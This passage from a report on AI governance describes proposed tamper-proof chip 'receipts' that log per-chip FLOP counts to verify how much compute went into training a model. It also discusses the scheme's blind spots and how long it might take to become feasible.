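**Hardware receipts.** A more ambitious idea is to have the chips themselves record the compute that went into a model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks all data going in and out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a group of such chips could count FLOP:

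1. The operator restarts every chip to clear its memory, and each chip's FLOP counter starts at zero.
2. When a chip sends data to another, it attaches a log of all the chips that could have contributed to the data, with a FLOP count for each.
3. The receiving chip merges this log with its own. If a chip appears in both, it keeps the higher count.
4. The finished weights leave the system with a signed log, and adding up its entries gives the total.

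Logging a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would include the first chip's work twice and reach 5,000. The log gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would be only about 30 megabytes.

Data from outside the system needs a separate check, because computation missing from the log may have produced it. An auditor could, for example, confirm that people wrote it.

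If a teacher model had also trained on equipped chips, its outputs would carry its training log. The student's total would then include all of the teacher's compute, as under the strictest accounting rule for Llama 4 Maverick. A treaty could instead subtract some of that compute, because the log lists each source separately.

Receipts traced back from the final weights would still miss most experiments. *Technical Options* notes that the count may leave out work whose output a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning examples. An abandoned training run could be missed in a similar way, because it influences the final model only through what the developers learned from it. López-Rauhut and colleagues report that about a quarter of Moshi's evaluation compute went into producing samples for people to judge. When a researcher listens to a sample and then types in a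 new setting, no log connects the sample to the setting. If an AI agent on equipped chips made the same decision, the log could include the experiment, so whether the experiment counted could depend on whether a person or an AI made the decision. The EU's exclusion for lessons learnt by humans creates the same inconsistency.

Inspectors could track experiments by collecting receipts for everything a data centre did. Petrie and colleagues describe how an operator could use such receipts to prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold. The receipts would have to show that no job contributed to such a run and that the jobs together account for the data centre's full capacity. The same receipts could support a cap on total development compute, but inspectors would need a rule for assigning experiments shared by several models.

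No such system is ready to use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure and support only simpler rules. Scher and colleagues think secure on-chip controls will take another two to five years to develop, so their draft would start with inspectors who have physical access to the chips.
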